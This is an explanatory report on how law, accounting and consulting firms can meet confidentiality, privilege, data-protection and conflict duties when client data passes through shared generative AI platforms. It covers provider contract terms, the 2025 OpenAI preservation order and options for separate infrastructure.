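# Client Confidentiality and Generative AI in Law, Accounting and Consulting Firms

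## What professional firms must keep secret, and where client data goes in a shared AI system

To advise clients, law, accounting and consulting firms collect information that the clients would not want others to see, such as the terms of a planned takeover, a disputed tax position or the profit margin on each product. A large firm holds such information for thousands of clients, some of whom compete with each other or oppose each other in court. It files its work by matter, meaning one piece of work for one client. When two matters have to be kept separate, the firm sets up an information barrier, which lawyers also call an ethical wall. It consists of rules and technical controls that keep staff on one matter from seeing the other client's files.

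Many of these firms now do part of their work with generative AI, mostly large language models, which are software that takes in text and writes text in reply. The whole firm usually shares a single internal platform, which uses a model operated by an outside provider. Material from many matters therefore passes through one system. How much that should worry a client depends on what the firm must keep secret and where the data goes after a user submits it.

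### Four duties

The duty of confidentiality is the widest. For solicitors in England and Wales, the main guidance is *Confidentiality of client information*, from their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The duty covers information about a client's affairs whatever its source, and it continues after the work ends and even after the client dies. The courts treat it as unqualified, so a firm that lets a secret out has breached it even if the firm took all reasonable steps to prevent that. The duty also forbids misuse, so a firm that used one client's file to help another without the first client's consent would breach it even if the second client never saw any of the file.

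Legal privilege is narrower than the duty of confidentiality, but stronger. It is the right to withhold certain lawyer-client communications and litigation documents from courts and opponents, and only the client can waive it. Disclosure can destroy it, and courts have begun to rule on whether typing material into an AI tool counts as disclosure. The SRA gives the example of a law firm that cited privilege when it refused to tell police what time a client had reached its office after an alleged assault. The court held that privilege did not cover the arrival time because it was not a communication for the purpose of legal advice. In the United States, the official comment on Minnesota's confidentiality rule for lawyers makes a similar distinction. Privilege applies when a tribunal tries to compel evidence about a client, while the confidentiality rule applies outside that setting and covers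 all information relating to the representation.

Data-protection law protects the people described in the data. They may be the client's employees or customers, or a witness for the other side, and many of them have never heard of the firm. The law governs the grounds on which the firm may process their data, how long the firm may keep it and what rights they have over it. The SRA does not cover these questions in its confidentiality guidance and tells firms to get separate advice.

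Conflict-of-interest duties concern loyalty. The SRA's *Conflicts of interest* defines a conflict as a situation where a solicitor's duties to act in the best interests of two or more clients clash in the same matter or a related one. Keeping the clients' information secret does not remove the conflict. In a judgment quoted in the case summary *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*, Lord Millett wrote that the bar on acting for both sides "has nothing to do with the confidentiality of client information".

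A firm can satisfy one duty and breach another. A law firm that acts for both sides of a lawsuit breaks the conflict rule even if it uses separate teams and no information passes between them. If it acts for only one side, and a junior lawyer pastes the client's price list into a public chatbot to tidy the formatting, the firm breaches confidentiality without having a conflict. Data-protection law hardly applies in that case because the list names no individual, and the list was probably never privileged because it is an ordinary business record.

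### Lawyers, accountants and consultants

Regulators can punish lawyers for a disclosure that harmed nobody. One law firm let a prospective buyer of the firm see unredacted documents from more than 7,000 client matters without the clients' knowledge. According to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), the seller received a large fine in 2018. The buyer was also fined, partly for viewing the documents. The buyer was a law firm too, but the fact that both firms owed confidentiality to their own clients did not protect them from the fines. The SRA also treats storing data with a cloud company as outsourcing, and notes that clients may not have understood or agreed that an unregulated third party would handle their information.

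Accountants answer to professional bodies and, for some work, to state regulators. In the United States the main text is the *Code of Professional Conduct* (2014), which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has updated through July 2026. Its basic rule forbids disclosing confidential client information without the client's specific consent. An accountant who uses an outside service provider can either sign a confidentiality agreement with the provider and obtain reasonable assurance that it has suitable controls, or ask for the client's consent. Much of the argument over AI in these firms is about which of these two options is good enough. An accountant who cannot demonstrate adequate safeguards against a significant threat to confidentiality has broken the rule, even if nothing leaked.

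Management consultants have no equivalent. In *Regulation of the consulting industry*, an Australian Senate inquiry reported that anyone may call themselves a consultant, no regulator can take that title away, and government clients hold consultants to account mainly through contract terms, which are slow and difficult to enforce. Australia has a professional body for consultants with a code of ethics, but only about 300 of roughly 90,000 consultants belong to it, and its heaviest penalty is expulsion. Some consultants fall under stricter rules because they are also accountants, lawyers or tax agents. KPMG, for instance, told the inquiry that all its partners must comply with the Australian accountants' code.

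A single firm can also employ people from several professions. The head of Australia's accounting ethics board told the same inquiry that the four largest accounting firms there earn on average 80 per cent of their revenue from consulting clients rather than audit clients. A platform at such a firm has users with quite different obligations, and a client may not know which ones apply to the person handling its file.

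### What firms build on top of a model

A language model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training that do not change in ordinary use. The model by itself therefore does not pass one user's question on to the next user. Client information enters a shared AI system by other routes, and confidentiality depends heavily on which route it takes.

Retrieval means searching a document store and adding the passages found to the model's input before it answers. The model uses those passages for that one reply, and its weights do not change. Safety depends on the search following each document's access control list, which records the people or groups allowed to open it.

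Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of documents, which changes the model's weights. A firm might do it so that drafts follow its house style. Whatever the model absorbs from the documents is stored in the weights, where nobody can set access permissions for individual paragraphs.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained for one purpose, that the firm can attach to a shared model or remove. The tax group and the litigation group can each have its own adapter while using the same model.

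An assistant is a saved configuration of a shared model. It has its own system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) and often its own documents. Making one doesn't require training the model.

An agent is a model that can take steps by itself, such as searching files, sending messages or running software. It works with the permissions the firm gives it, so it can mistakenly move client data as well as display it.

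*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) shows why firms want shared AI systems. In 2025 KPMG took an AI assistant that SAP, a software company, also sells to KPMG's competitors. Without training a new model, KPMG applied the assistant to 200,000 pages of internal documentation on past system migrations and terabytes of curated material from earlier projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. KPMG's advantage came from its archive, which no rival could buy. But a professional firm's archive of past projects is largely a record of work for clients, so pooling more of it makes the assistant more useful while also making more secrets searchable in one place.

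### The path of one prompt

A lawyer working on the purchase of a manufacturer might ask the firm's platform which of the manufacturer's supply contracts lapse if it changes hands. In a typical set-up, each stage of processing the question leaves copies of client data.

| Stage | Copy of client data | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer types the question and attaches a contract | The laptop, and sometimes the cloud service of the firm's security software | The lawyer, IT staff, the security supplier |
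| The firm's platform receives it | Chat history in the platform's database | Platform administrators, and anyone with whom the lawyer shares the chat |
| The platform searches the firm's documents | A search index, which the firm made earlier and which holds passages from the files | Search administrators, and any user to whom the search returns a passage |
| The platform sends the question and the passages to the provider's model | The provider's working memory, and often a log that the provider keeps for a time to detect abuse | Authorised staff of the provider and of its suppliers |
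| The answer comes back | Chat history again, then any memo or email into which the lawyer pastes it | Everyone who can open the memo or email |
| The firm records the exchange | Audit logs and backups | IT and compliance staff, the backup supplier |

The search index is easy to overlook because it exists before anyone asks a question. It copies material from the document system, and the copy is protected only by the permissions that were transferred with it. If the firm closes a file to some staff on Monday but the index is not updated until Thursday, those staff can still search the file for three days. Answers can also lose the restrictions placed on their sources. A memo that summarises twelve restricted contracts is a new document, and it takes its permissions from the folder where the lawyer saves it.

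A firm may also not know what its suppliers, or an affiliate's suppliers, do with client data. Kolochenko's *How to Protect Your Law Firm's Data in the Era of GenAI* describes security products that send suspicious files from a firm's laptops to the vendor's cloud without the firm knowing. It also describes a law firm that shares data with an affiliated firm under a sound agreement. The affiliate's backup company has a clause in its own contract that lets it train AI on the backups, and neither law firm has noticed it.

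Providers often offer business customers zero data retention, a promise not to store inputs and outputs after answering a request. This covers the log in the fourth row of the table, but not the copies in the other rows, which belong to the firm or its other suppliers.

### Three kinds of leak

Client data can leak to the provider or the public. In the familiar case, an employee uses a free public chatbot whose operator keeps the text and may train on it. Kolochenko gives the example of a busy associate who uploads a confidential brief to get a summary. Klemchuk's *AI Risks for In-House and Outside Counsel*, a 2026 overview from a Texas law firm, contrasts such tools with business accounts, where OpenAI, for example, does not train on customers' content. Contracts can do a lot to protect client data, as long as staff use the account the firm pays for and someone reads the vendor's updated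 terms. Kolochenko warns that some vendors announce changes to their terms deep inside a monthly newsletter.

Outsiders can also reach client data by breaking in or by finding storage that its owner has left open by mistake. Kolochenko describes criminals and data brokers who look for such storage, and cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that customers' own errors would account for 99 per cent of cloud security incidents through 2025. This risk is older than AI, but the platform adds more copies of the data in its index, chat history and logs, and each copy needs the same care as the original.

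The remaining risk is that client data leaks to colleagues inside the firm who should not see it. In most companies this is a modest problem, because staff who see each other's files still work for the same side. A professional firm, however, may serve clients who compete with each other. The AICPA code mentions sales, purchases and gross profit percentages as figures an accountant may hold for two rivals at once, and the person a client has to worry about is the accountant in the same firm who advises its competitor. Encryption against outsiders and zero data retention do not prevent this leak, because the colleague has a valid login.

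The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, had engaged KPMG's forensic accountants for a large lawsuit. Between 1996 and 1998, some 168 KPMG staff worked on his affairs and learned what he owned, where it was and which companies he held it through. KPMG also audited Brunei's state investment agency. In July 1998, about two months after the work for the prince ended, the agency hired KPMG to trace money missing from its funds. The investigation was likely to lead to the prince, but KPMG did not tell him about it or ask for his consent.

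KPMG did build a barrier. It picked staff who confirmed that they held none of his confidential information, gave the London team a restricted room in a separate building and its own file servers, and deleted the electronic records of the earlier project. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) quotes a description of the firm as "very experienced in the erection and operation of information barriers". The Lords still stopped the work. KPMG had to show that there was no real risk of the information reaching the new team, and it could not, because it had set up the barrier just for this job, inside one department, between large and changing teams whose members were used to working together. Lord Hope added that the courts should be strict because, after a leak, it may be very difficult to prove how the information got out and who received it.

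It is unclear how that reasoning applies to software. The SRA's examples of effective measures still include separate servers and even separate printers, and a shared AI platform seems to reduce that kind of separation. But KPMG's barrier was weak because people talked to each other and the firm set it up in a hurry. If they work, permissions that a firm sets when it opens each matter and that software enforces might reduce both problems.

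Colleagues can pass on secrets deliberately. Peter Collins, a partner at PwC Australia, advised the Australian Treasury on multinational tax avoidance and shared what he learned with colleagues at home and abroad. Government News reported that a Senate committee found the firm made at least $2.5 million from it. The Department of Finance's *Examination of PwC Australia's ethical soundness* (2025) also records a failure to manage the resulting conflicts of interest. Collins knew what he was sharing, and emails later showed who had received it. A shared AI system could reveal secrets without anyone knowing, and without a record of who received them. A consultant could ask an innocent question about pricing in an industry and get an answer that draws on a rival client's file, without opening the file or learning that it exists.

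Klemchuk warns that what one lawyer types into an internal tool may surface in work for a different client. The overview attributes this to models that learn from their users, but most business systems don't work that way, since the model's weights stay fixed during use. Client data is more likely to leak through a search that ignores permissions, a chat or assistant shared too widely, or fine-tuning on files from many clients.

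### Four views on what to do

Some firms and advisers would rent a shared commercial model and rely on the contract with its provider, as they already do for email and cloud storage. Others want separate infrastructure, such as an open-weight model, whose published weights let a firm run it on machines it controls. A third approach is to let each client allow, limit or refuse the use of AI on its own matters. A fourth is to build one central platform and give each practice group its own module, with assistants, document collections, adapters or agents that only authorized people can access.

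## The case for shared commercial AI under contract

Professional firms have let outside companies handle client secrets for decades. Couriers carry their documents, email providers store their messages and cloud companies host whole filing systems, and an employee at any of these companies could in principle read a client's papers. People who favour renting a shared commercial model argue that its provider is in the same position, because it handles client text to perform a service under a contract that limits what it may do with the text. Professional bodies have accepted that arrangement before. The AICPA's code, for example, gives accountants the option of using a confidentiality agreement.

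Most of the detailed argument comes from American lawyers. The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct, and states adopt their own versions of them. The ABA's ethics committee has published opinions on new technology since the 1990s.

### From email to language models

In Formal Opinion 99-413 (1999), the committee decided that lawyers could ordinarily send client information by unencrypted email without asking the client. It knew that administrators at the email provider could open messages for maintenance or compliance. But federal law and the providers' own policies limited when they could do this, so a lawyer could still reasonably expect privacy. The committee pointed out that commercial mail services reserve the right to inspect packages, and nobody thinks their customers have given up privacy. It made an exception for highly sensitive material. *ABA Formal Opinion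 11-459*, a later American Bar Association opinion, notes that the 1999 committee also cautioned lawyers to consult their clients and follow their instructions.

In 2012, the ABA added paragraph (c) to Model Rule 1.6, its confidentiality rule. The paragraph requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure of client information and unauthorised access to it. Under Comment 18 of the official commentary, a leak does not break the rule if the lawyer made such efforts. The English duty makes no such allowance, so an English firm can't simply rely on the same argument.

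Formal Opinion 477R (2017) applied the amended rule to email and cybersecurity. The committee accepted that lawyers must sometimes encrypt their email, a conclusion it had resisted in 1999, according to Colorado Legal Ethics' *ABA Issues Updated E-mail Guidance* (2017). Under the opinion, where strong security is hard to obtain or afford, the lawyer may need to explain the cost to the client and get informed consent.

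*AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*, a 2026 article by Leben, a law professor and former appeals judge, extends this line of opinions to AI. Leben gives two reasons why a lawyer would not need specific consent for each use of an AI tool. If the provider's access to client text is narrow enough, sending the text may not count as revealing it, just as handing a letter to a courier doesn't. If it does count, Rule 1.6(a) still permits disclosures that the client has impliedly authorised because the lawyer needs them to do the work.

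The comparison with email has weaknesses. The 1999 committee relied partly on a federal statute that restricted email providers. Leben names no equivalent for AI providers, so confidentiality depends more on the contract. An AI platform with retrieval may also send the provider passages from dozens of documents to answer one question, whereas an email contains only what its author chose to send. Finally, the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) requires informed consent for certain AI tools because they learn from what their users type. Leben accepts this last point and limits his argument to tools whose terms rule out training. He also concedes that no formal opinion has yet stated his conclusion explicitly.

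### Five factors and a box of medical records

Comment 18 lists five factors for deciding whether a lawyer's efforts were reasonable. Leben gives the example of a lawyer in a personal-injury case who must summarise thousands of pages of medical records before a deadline. Suppose she has an account with a provider that does not train on her files and removes them within 30 days after she deletes them. She wants to know whether she needs stronger protection, such as zero data retention or a model on her own machines.

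1. Sensitivity of the information. This is high. The records may cover addiction or psychiatric treatment that has nothing to do with the accident.
2. Likelihood of disclosure without the extra safeguard. This is probably low, though nobody can put a good number on it. Leben stresses that the comparison is a marginal one. What matters is how much risk the stronger product would remove from the account she already has, rather than how risky AI is in general.
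3. Cost of the safeguard. Buying and maintaining her own hardware could eat up much of the fee on a modest claim.
4. Difficulty of putting it in place. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* offers zero data retention only to "qualifying organizations", and a small practice may have nobody who can run a model itself.
5. Effect on the client's representation. Without the tool, someone reads every page by hand. The client may pay for those hours, or the lawyer may miss something in the rush.

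The first factor favours more protection and the other four mostly favour using the account she has. Leben suggests easy precautions that would add some protection. She could open a temporary workspace for the records, upload only those she needs, tell the system to use pseudonyms in its summaries, move only the summaries into her main workspace, and then delete the temporary one.

The pseudonyms protect the client from people who see the summary later, but not from the provider, because the model has to read the original records, names included, to write the summary. To keep the names from the provider, she would have to remove them before uploading the records.

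For routine hospital notes about a broken leg, the account with these precautions is probably enough. If the client were a well-known politician with a psychiatric history, the sensitivity of the records could outweigh the other factors, and the lawyer should ask the client or keep the records off the tool. A court's protective order or the client's instructions can also forbid the upload, regardless of the five factors.

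### Must a lawyer buy the most secure product?

Leben thinks much professional commentary treats a rule requiring reasonable efforts as if it required the safest product on sale. If lawyers had to adopt every security improvement immediately, he argues, the minimum standard would rise whenever a vendor launched a more expensive tier. Lawyers practising alone would find that standard harder to meet than large firms would. A large firm has procurement staff and security officers who can negotiate retention periods and audit rights, while a solo lawyer has to rely on the vendor's public terms, the product's settings and her own habits. In *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), a federal court in Colorado acknowledged a similar disadvantage for people who represent themselves.

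Small practices seem unsure what the rules allow. *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?* (Diab, 2026) describes lawyers who find ChatGPT and Claude useful and fairly cheap but do not know whether they may upload client documents. Leben found no formal ethics opinion that applies the cost factor to the choice between consumer and enterprise AI, and notes that the ABA committee left cost out when it listed the factors in Opinion 512. State guidance varies. The Texas ethics committee warned lawyers against unnecessarily avoiding technology that could save clients money. Florida's bar allows AI only where the lawyer can "reasonably guarantee" compliance, which sounds stricter than a requirement of reasonable efforts.

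Leben is right that the rule doesn't require the best product available, but the minimum rises over time. The committee did not require encrypted email in 1999, but by 2017 it sometimes did. Protections that only large firms can negotiate today may become ordinary in the same way.

The argument from cost also weakens as the firm grows. A global accounting firm can afford the enterprise tier and the staff to supervise it, so it can hardly use the third and fourth factors to justify choosing less protection. Firms that hold the secrets of many rival clients have the most to lose, and they have to defend shared commercial AI on the ground that the remaining risk is small. Whether the risk is small depends on what the contract requires the provider to do.

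### What the contract terms prevent

OpenAI publishes many of its terms for business customers, and they show how far such promises go.

A ban on training keeps client text out of the model's weights, so the model can't later reproduce it for another customer. OpenAI's services agreement forbids the company to use a business customer's content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees, and its enterprise privacy page, updated in January 2026, describes the same default. A firm therefore needs to control who can give that consent on its behalf. The ban doesn't limit how long OpenAI stores the text or who can read it in the meantime. Staff who use personal accounts have to turn training off themselves.

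Retention limits reduce what a thief or a court could find at the provider. For ChatGPT, the 30-day period in OpenAI's terms starts when someone deletes a chat. According to OpenAI's guide to its business plans, ChatGPT Business and Enterprise keep chats indefinitely by default. Enterprise customers can set their own limit of at least 90 days, but a firm that never changes the setting could build up years of client material on OpenAI's servers. For the API, which a firm's own platform uses to send requests to the model, OpenAI automatically removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days.

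Limits on staff access deal with curious or careless employees at the provider. Under a November 2024 version of OpenAI's *Security Measures*, only employees whose jobs involve supporting the service get credentials for the systems that run it, and OpenAI logs requests for access to stored data. Some people can still read client text. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, an archived copy from July 2026, records that OpenAI may also run any business data through automated content classifiers and safety tools. Leben compares this kind of access to the mail company's right to inspect packages. Customers can also hold their own encryption keys, which protects stored data, but an ordinary model needs readable text to answer.

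Clauses on subcontractors extend the provider's duties to the companies it hires. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) required these subcontractors to provide comparable protection and made OpenAI liable for what they did, up to the liability cap in the main agreement. A customer who objected to a new subcontractor could only cancel the affected service and get back its prepaid fees. A newer addendum took effect in January 2026, so a firm should check whether that remedy has changed. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, set out safeguards for contractors who do professional work for it. A refund does little for a client whose secret has already reached a subcontractor. The firm may also never learn about a subcontractor's own suppliers, as with the backup company in Kolochenko's example.

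Deletion clauses let a firm clear its material when a matter ends or a client leaves. OpenAI promises to delete material within 30 days, except anything the law requires it to keep. Consumer terms can have further exceptions. Under Anthropic's, which Leben cites, the company deletes conversations from its storage within 30 days of the user's request but keeps some flagged chats and user feedback for longer.

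Audit rights let a firm check whether the provider keeps these promises, but small firms usually can't negotiate them. OpenAI gives customers compliance documents through an online portal. Such documents can help a firm show that it investigated the provider's controls before signing, but they are unlikely to reveal whether anyone opened a particular client's file.

Two other clauses leave risk with the firm. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, prevail over the customer's agreement if the two conflict, so a firm that has negotiated special protections should check each revision of the terms against them. The customer also promises in the services agreement that it has every permission it needs to submit the text. If a client has forbidden AI and an associate uploads its file anyway, the firm has broken its promises to both the client and OpenAI.

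### The regulator's warning and other objections

The English regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, warned in *Misuse of AI* (2026), a notice of 17 August, that free and paid tools alike may lack the contractual and technical safeguards solicitors need. It said firms should enter client information only where they have appropriate contractual, technical and organisational safeguards. They should satisfy themselves that the data stays in a secure environment, that unauthorised third parties can't access it, that nobody trains a model on it without explicit and appropriate authority, and that nobody keeps it longer than necessary. Solicitors who disregard the notice risk disciplinary action.

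The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. The Law Society Gazette and the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026) both give this figure and list inaccurate legal citations, supervision and confidentiality among the issues under investigation. Neither breaks the reports down by type, so it is unclear how many involved client confidentiality. The total also doesn't show how often solicitors misuse AI, since some misuse goes unnoticed and some reports may be unfounded.

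Supporters of commercial AI can accept most of the SRA's notice. The confidentiality incidents it describes involve staff putting client information into public tools, and the UK tribunal remarks it quotes concern the same practice. The SRA does not tell firms which kind of system to buy, and it asks for care with in-house systems too. A good contract can commit the vendor to several of the notice's requirements.

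Under the notice, a firm cannot rely on the contract alone. It also has to configure the product properly, train staff, decide which files they may upload and check what they do. These measures can also protect the firm when an employee ignores them. Leben describes *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an American case about false citations. The court sanctioned three individual lawyers but released the law firm Butler Snow from sanctions because it had AI policies and had repeatedly warned its lawyers.

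Another objection is that customers often can't tell what they have agreed to. Cook (2026), in *Assessing Risk & Protecting Personal Data*, looked for the data terms of CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI tool for legal research and drafting. In a line under the prompt box, the company once told users that their data was private and secure, but in the linked document it promised only policies "designed to minimize use of sensitive data" in AI models, which did not rule out training on a client's file. By early 2026 the line was gone. Users had to open a sidebar, select "legal information" and choose among seven items, and Cook still found it hard to tell whether the company kept prompts and trained on them.

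A large firm can refuse to sign until the vendor answers that question in writing, but a lawyer who subscribes online can't. Leben's advice to read and document the current terms is of limited use to her when those terms are unclear. His argument doesn't cover her unless she can establish that the vendor doesn't train on her files.

Contracts don't prevent software faults either. Cook describes a 2023 ChatGPT bug that exposed payment details from 1.2 per cent of subscriber accounts, along with parts of users' chat histories. A firm's own servers can have bugs too, so the incident is a better argument for keeping less data than for avoiding commercial providers. Refusing to provide an approved tool is also risky, because some staff will probably use public ones. Cook cites a 2025 report in which 8.5 per cent of employees' prompts to popular AI tools contained sensitive data.

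### A court order against deletion

A copyright lawsuit tested OpenAI's deletion promises in 2025. The New York Times and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say that it had done so or would. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, report that the judge declined to reconsider a few days later.

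The order affected some customers more than others. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains which products the order covered and how the company normally handles data from those products.

| Product | OpenAI's normal practice | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it | Yes |
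| ChatGPT Team, since renamed Business | The same, with each user deciding what to keep | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | The same, with the customer's administrators setting the retention period | No |
| API | Removes inputs and outputs from logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Never stores inputs or outputs | No |

A ten-lawyer practice would be more likely to have Team than Enterprise, so the order affected the kind of firm that Leben worries about. Even if such a firm had chosen a business plan, read the terms and deleted a client's documents at the end of the matter, OpenAI would have had to keep the logs. Keeping them did not break OpenAI's contract, because its terms allowed for legal requirements. The judge clarified on 27 May that the order excluded Enterprise customers, but a judge in another case might decide differently. Customers with zero data retention were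 in a stronger position, since OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, mostly news sites. In October 2025 the company said that the remaining data, from April to September of that year, was stored securely, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that it would not go to the Times or the court "at this time".

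The plaintiffs did obtain other logs, because OpenAI had to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the district court upheld this requirement on 5 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and that the sample excluded Enterprise, Business and API customers. If a lawyer pasted a client's contract into a personal account during that period, the chat could be in the sample, and removing names might not disguise an unusual deal.

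Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs. In July the news organisations asked for sanctions and accused the company of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A provider can therefore face a legal claim for deleting data that its customers want deleted. Notice clauses may not help much. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Data Processing Addendum*, from August 2026, quotes a clause that obliges OpenAI to tell customers about binding demands from law-enforcement authorities where the law allows it, but the 2025 order came from a private lawsuit. Zero data retention protects a firm that uses OpenAI against such an order better than a promise to delete does, provided that OpenAI accepts the firm as a qualifying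 organisation.

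## The case for separate infrastructure

Zero data retention would have kept a firm's files out of the logs that OpenAI had to preserve in 2025, but the firm must still trust the provider to delete its data, because it can't inspect the provider's data centre for remaining copies of, say, a client's bid price. People who favour separate infrastructure conclude that sensitive work should run where the firm controls the hardware, the encryption keys or both.

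The argument for separate infrastructure is strongest where a leak would do lasting damage. If a planned takeover leaks, the target's share price can rise within minutes, and the buyer may have to pay more or give up the deal. Vendors also have a motive to keep the data they receive. Kolochenko points out that legal AI products need real legal documents for training, which are scarce, and that some vendors change their terms with immediate or even retroactive effect so that they can use customers' data. A firm that doesn't send its files to a vendor doesn't have to watch for these changes.

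### Who can read the data, and when

Firms can separate their AI work from other customers' in several ways, which protect against different people.

Cloud companies give each customer a tenant, a logically separate area on a service that many customers share. With a dedicated tenant, the provider also reserves machines or a copy of the model for one customer. This makes a software fault less likely to expose one customer's data to another. The provider still runs the machines, so its administrators could technically read the data.

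A firm can instead hold the encryption keys for the files it stores with the provider. The provider's software then needs the firm's key to open a file, and the firm can withdraw the key.

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) describes it as a secure enclave within the processor that isolates the data and the program from the rest of the system. The enclave's memory is unreadable from outside, even to the cloud company that owns the machine.

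Finally, a firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that no AI provider receives the text at all.

| Arrangement | Who can read stored files | Who can read text while the model works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cloud tenant | The firm and the provider's administrators | The firm and the provider's administrators |
| Keys held by the firm | The firm, and the provider's software whenever the firm's key unlocks a file | The firm, and anyone who controls the provider's machine |
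| Confidential computing | Depends on who holds the keys | The firm, and anyone who can defeat the chip's protection |
| Open-weight model on the firm's machines | The firm's administrators, and any IT contractor with access | The same people |

### Why holding the keys is not enough

Suppose a firm stores an encrypted supply contract with a provider and keeps the key. When a lawyer asks whether the contract lapses on a change of ownership, the provider's software uses the key to decrypt the file. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that the model combines with its weights to compute a reply. If the file stayed encrypted, the model would receive seemingly random characters and could not produce a useful answer about the contract.

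The contract therefore sits in the machine's memory in readable form, at least for a few seconds. Anyone who controls the machine at that moment could copy the contract, and withdrawing the key later would not affect the copy. The keys still protect stored data. A thief who steals the provider's disks gets only encrypted files, and so does a court that orders the provider to hand over what it stores, as long as the provider can't use the key itself.

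Lawyers can easily miss the difference between renting an AI service and renting a server. *Das Potenzial von Open Source KI im Kontext von Datenschutz und Berufsgeheimnis* (Burkhalter, Rolshoven et al., 2026), a study from Bern University of Applied Sciences, explains that a rented AI service has to process plain text, whereas a law firm can encrypt its files on a rented server so that only the firm has access. This is true of stored files, but if the firm also runs its model on the rented server, the text has to be readable in that server's memory too. The advantage is therefore smaller than the study suggests.

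Homomorphic encryption allows computers to calculate with encrypted data, but in 2024 Shrestha and colleagues judged it too slow for real-time use. They tried to hide prompts from the server by running the first and last layers of the model on the customer's machine, which sent only intermediate numbers to outside servers that ran the layers in between. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, normally produced about 40 tokens a second. It produced at best 4.3 with the middle layers on one outside server, and about one with the layers divided between two servers.

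The method also assumes that the outside servers don't have the part of the model that turns words into numbers. Anyone can download that part of Llama, so a server operator who recognised the model might be able to recover the prompt.

Confidential computing avoids most of this delay because the model works on ordinary readable text inside the protected hardware. Shrestha and colleagues noted that graphics processors, the chips that run most language models, had only recently begun to support it with Nvidia's H100. The firm still has to trust the chip's designer, and before sending anything it should check that the protected area is running the expected software. It also needs to know where the answer goes, because a contract summary loses the hardware's protection if the provider's application writes it to an ordinary log.

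### Criminal law and professional secrecy

In Germany, a lawyer who reveals a client's secret can go to prison. Section 203 of the Criminal Code covers lawyers, notaries, public accountants and tax consultants, among others, but not management consultants. The maximum sentence is one year, or two if the offender acts for payment or intends to harm someone.

Since 2017, this law has expressly allowed professionals to use cloud providers, though supporters of separate infrastructure sometimes treat it as a reason to keep client data away from them. RAK Düsseldorf's *Merkblatt zu § 43e BRAO* (2018), a leaflet from the Düsseldorf bar, traces the change to an act of 30 October 2017, which amended section 203 and added section 43e to the federal statute on lawyers. Professionals may now reveal secrets to outsiders who assist with their work, as far as this is necessary to use the outsiders' services.

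In exchange, the outsiders became criminally liable as well. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, presents this liability as compensation for the weaker protection that comes from involving more people. The professional must make sure the provider is under a formal duty of secrecy. If the professional neglects this and the provider leaks a secret, the professional also commits an offence. The provider has to bind its own subcontractors in the same way, so a firm needs to know that every company in the chain has bound the next.

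The best argument left for local models rests on the words "as far as this is necessary". A provider needs the text of a contract to answer a question about it. It less obviously needs to keep the text for 30 days, or to let its staff read it when checking for abuse. A firm that runs its own model doesn't have to settle whether that retention and review are necessary.

Professional bodies seem to want their members to use AI, but carefully. In December 2024, RAK Hamburg, the Hamburg bar, reported on a German Federal Bar guide to using AI within lawyers' professional rules. A year later, RAK Hamburg's *Leitfaden des CCBE zum Umgang der Anwaltschaft mit KI* (2025) reported that the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe had adopted its own guide. WPK's *Fragen und Antworten zum Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der WP-Praxis* (2026), from the German Chamber of Public Accountants,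 is intended to make AI more accessible to auditors. German lawyers can also rely on consent, since a disclosure that the client has agreed to is not a breach under BRAK's *BORA* (2025), the Federal Bar's professional rules.

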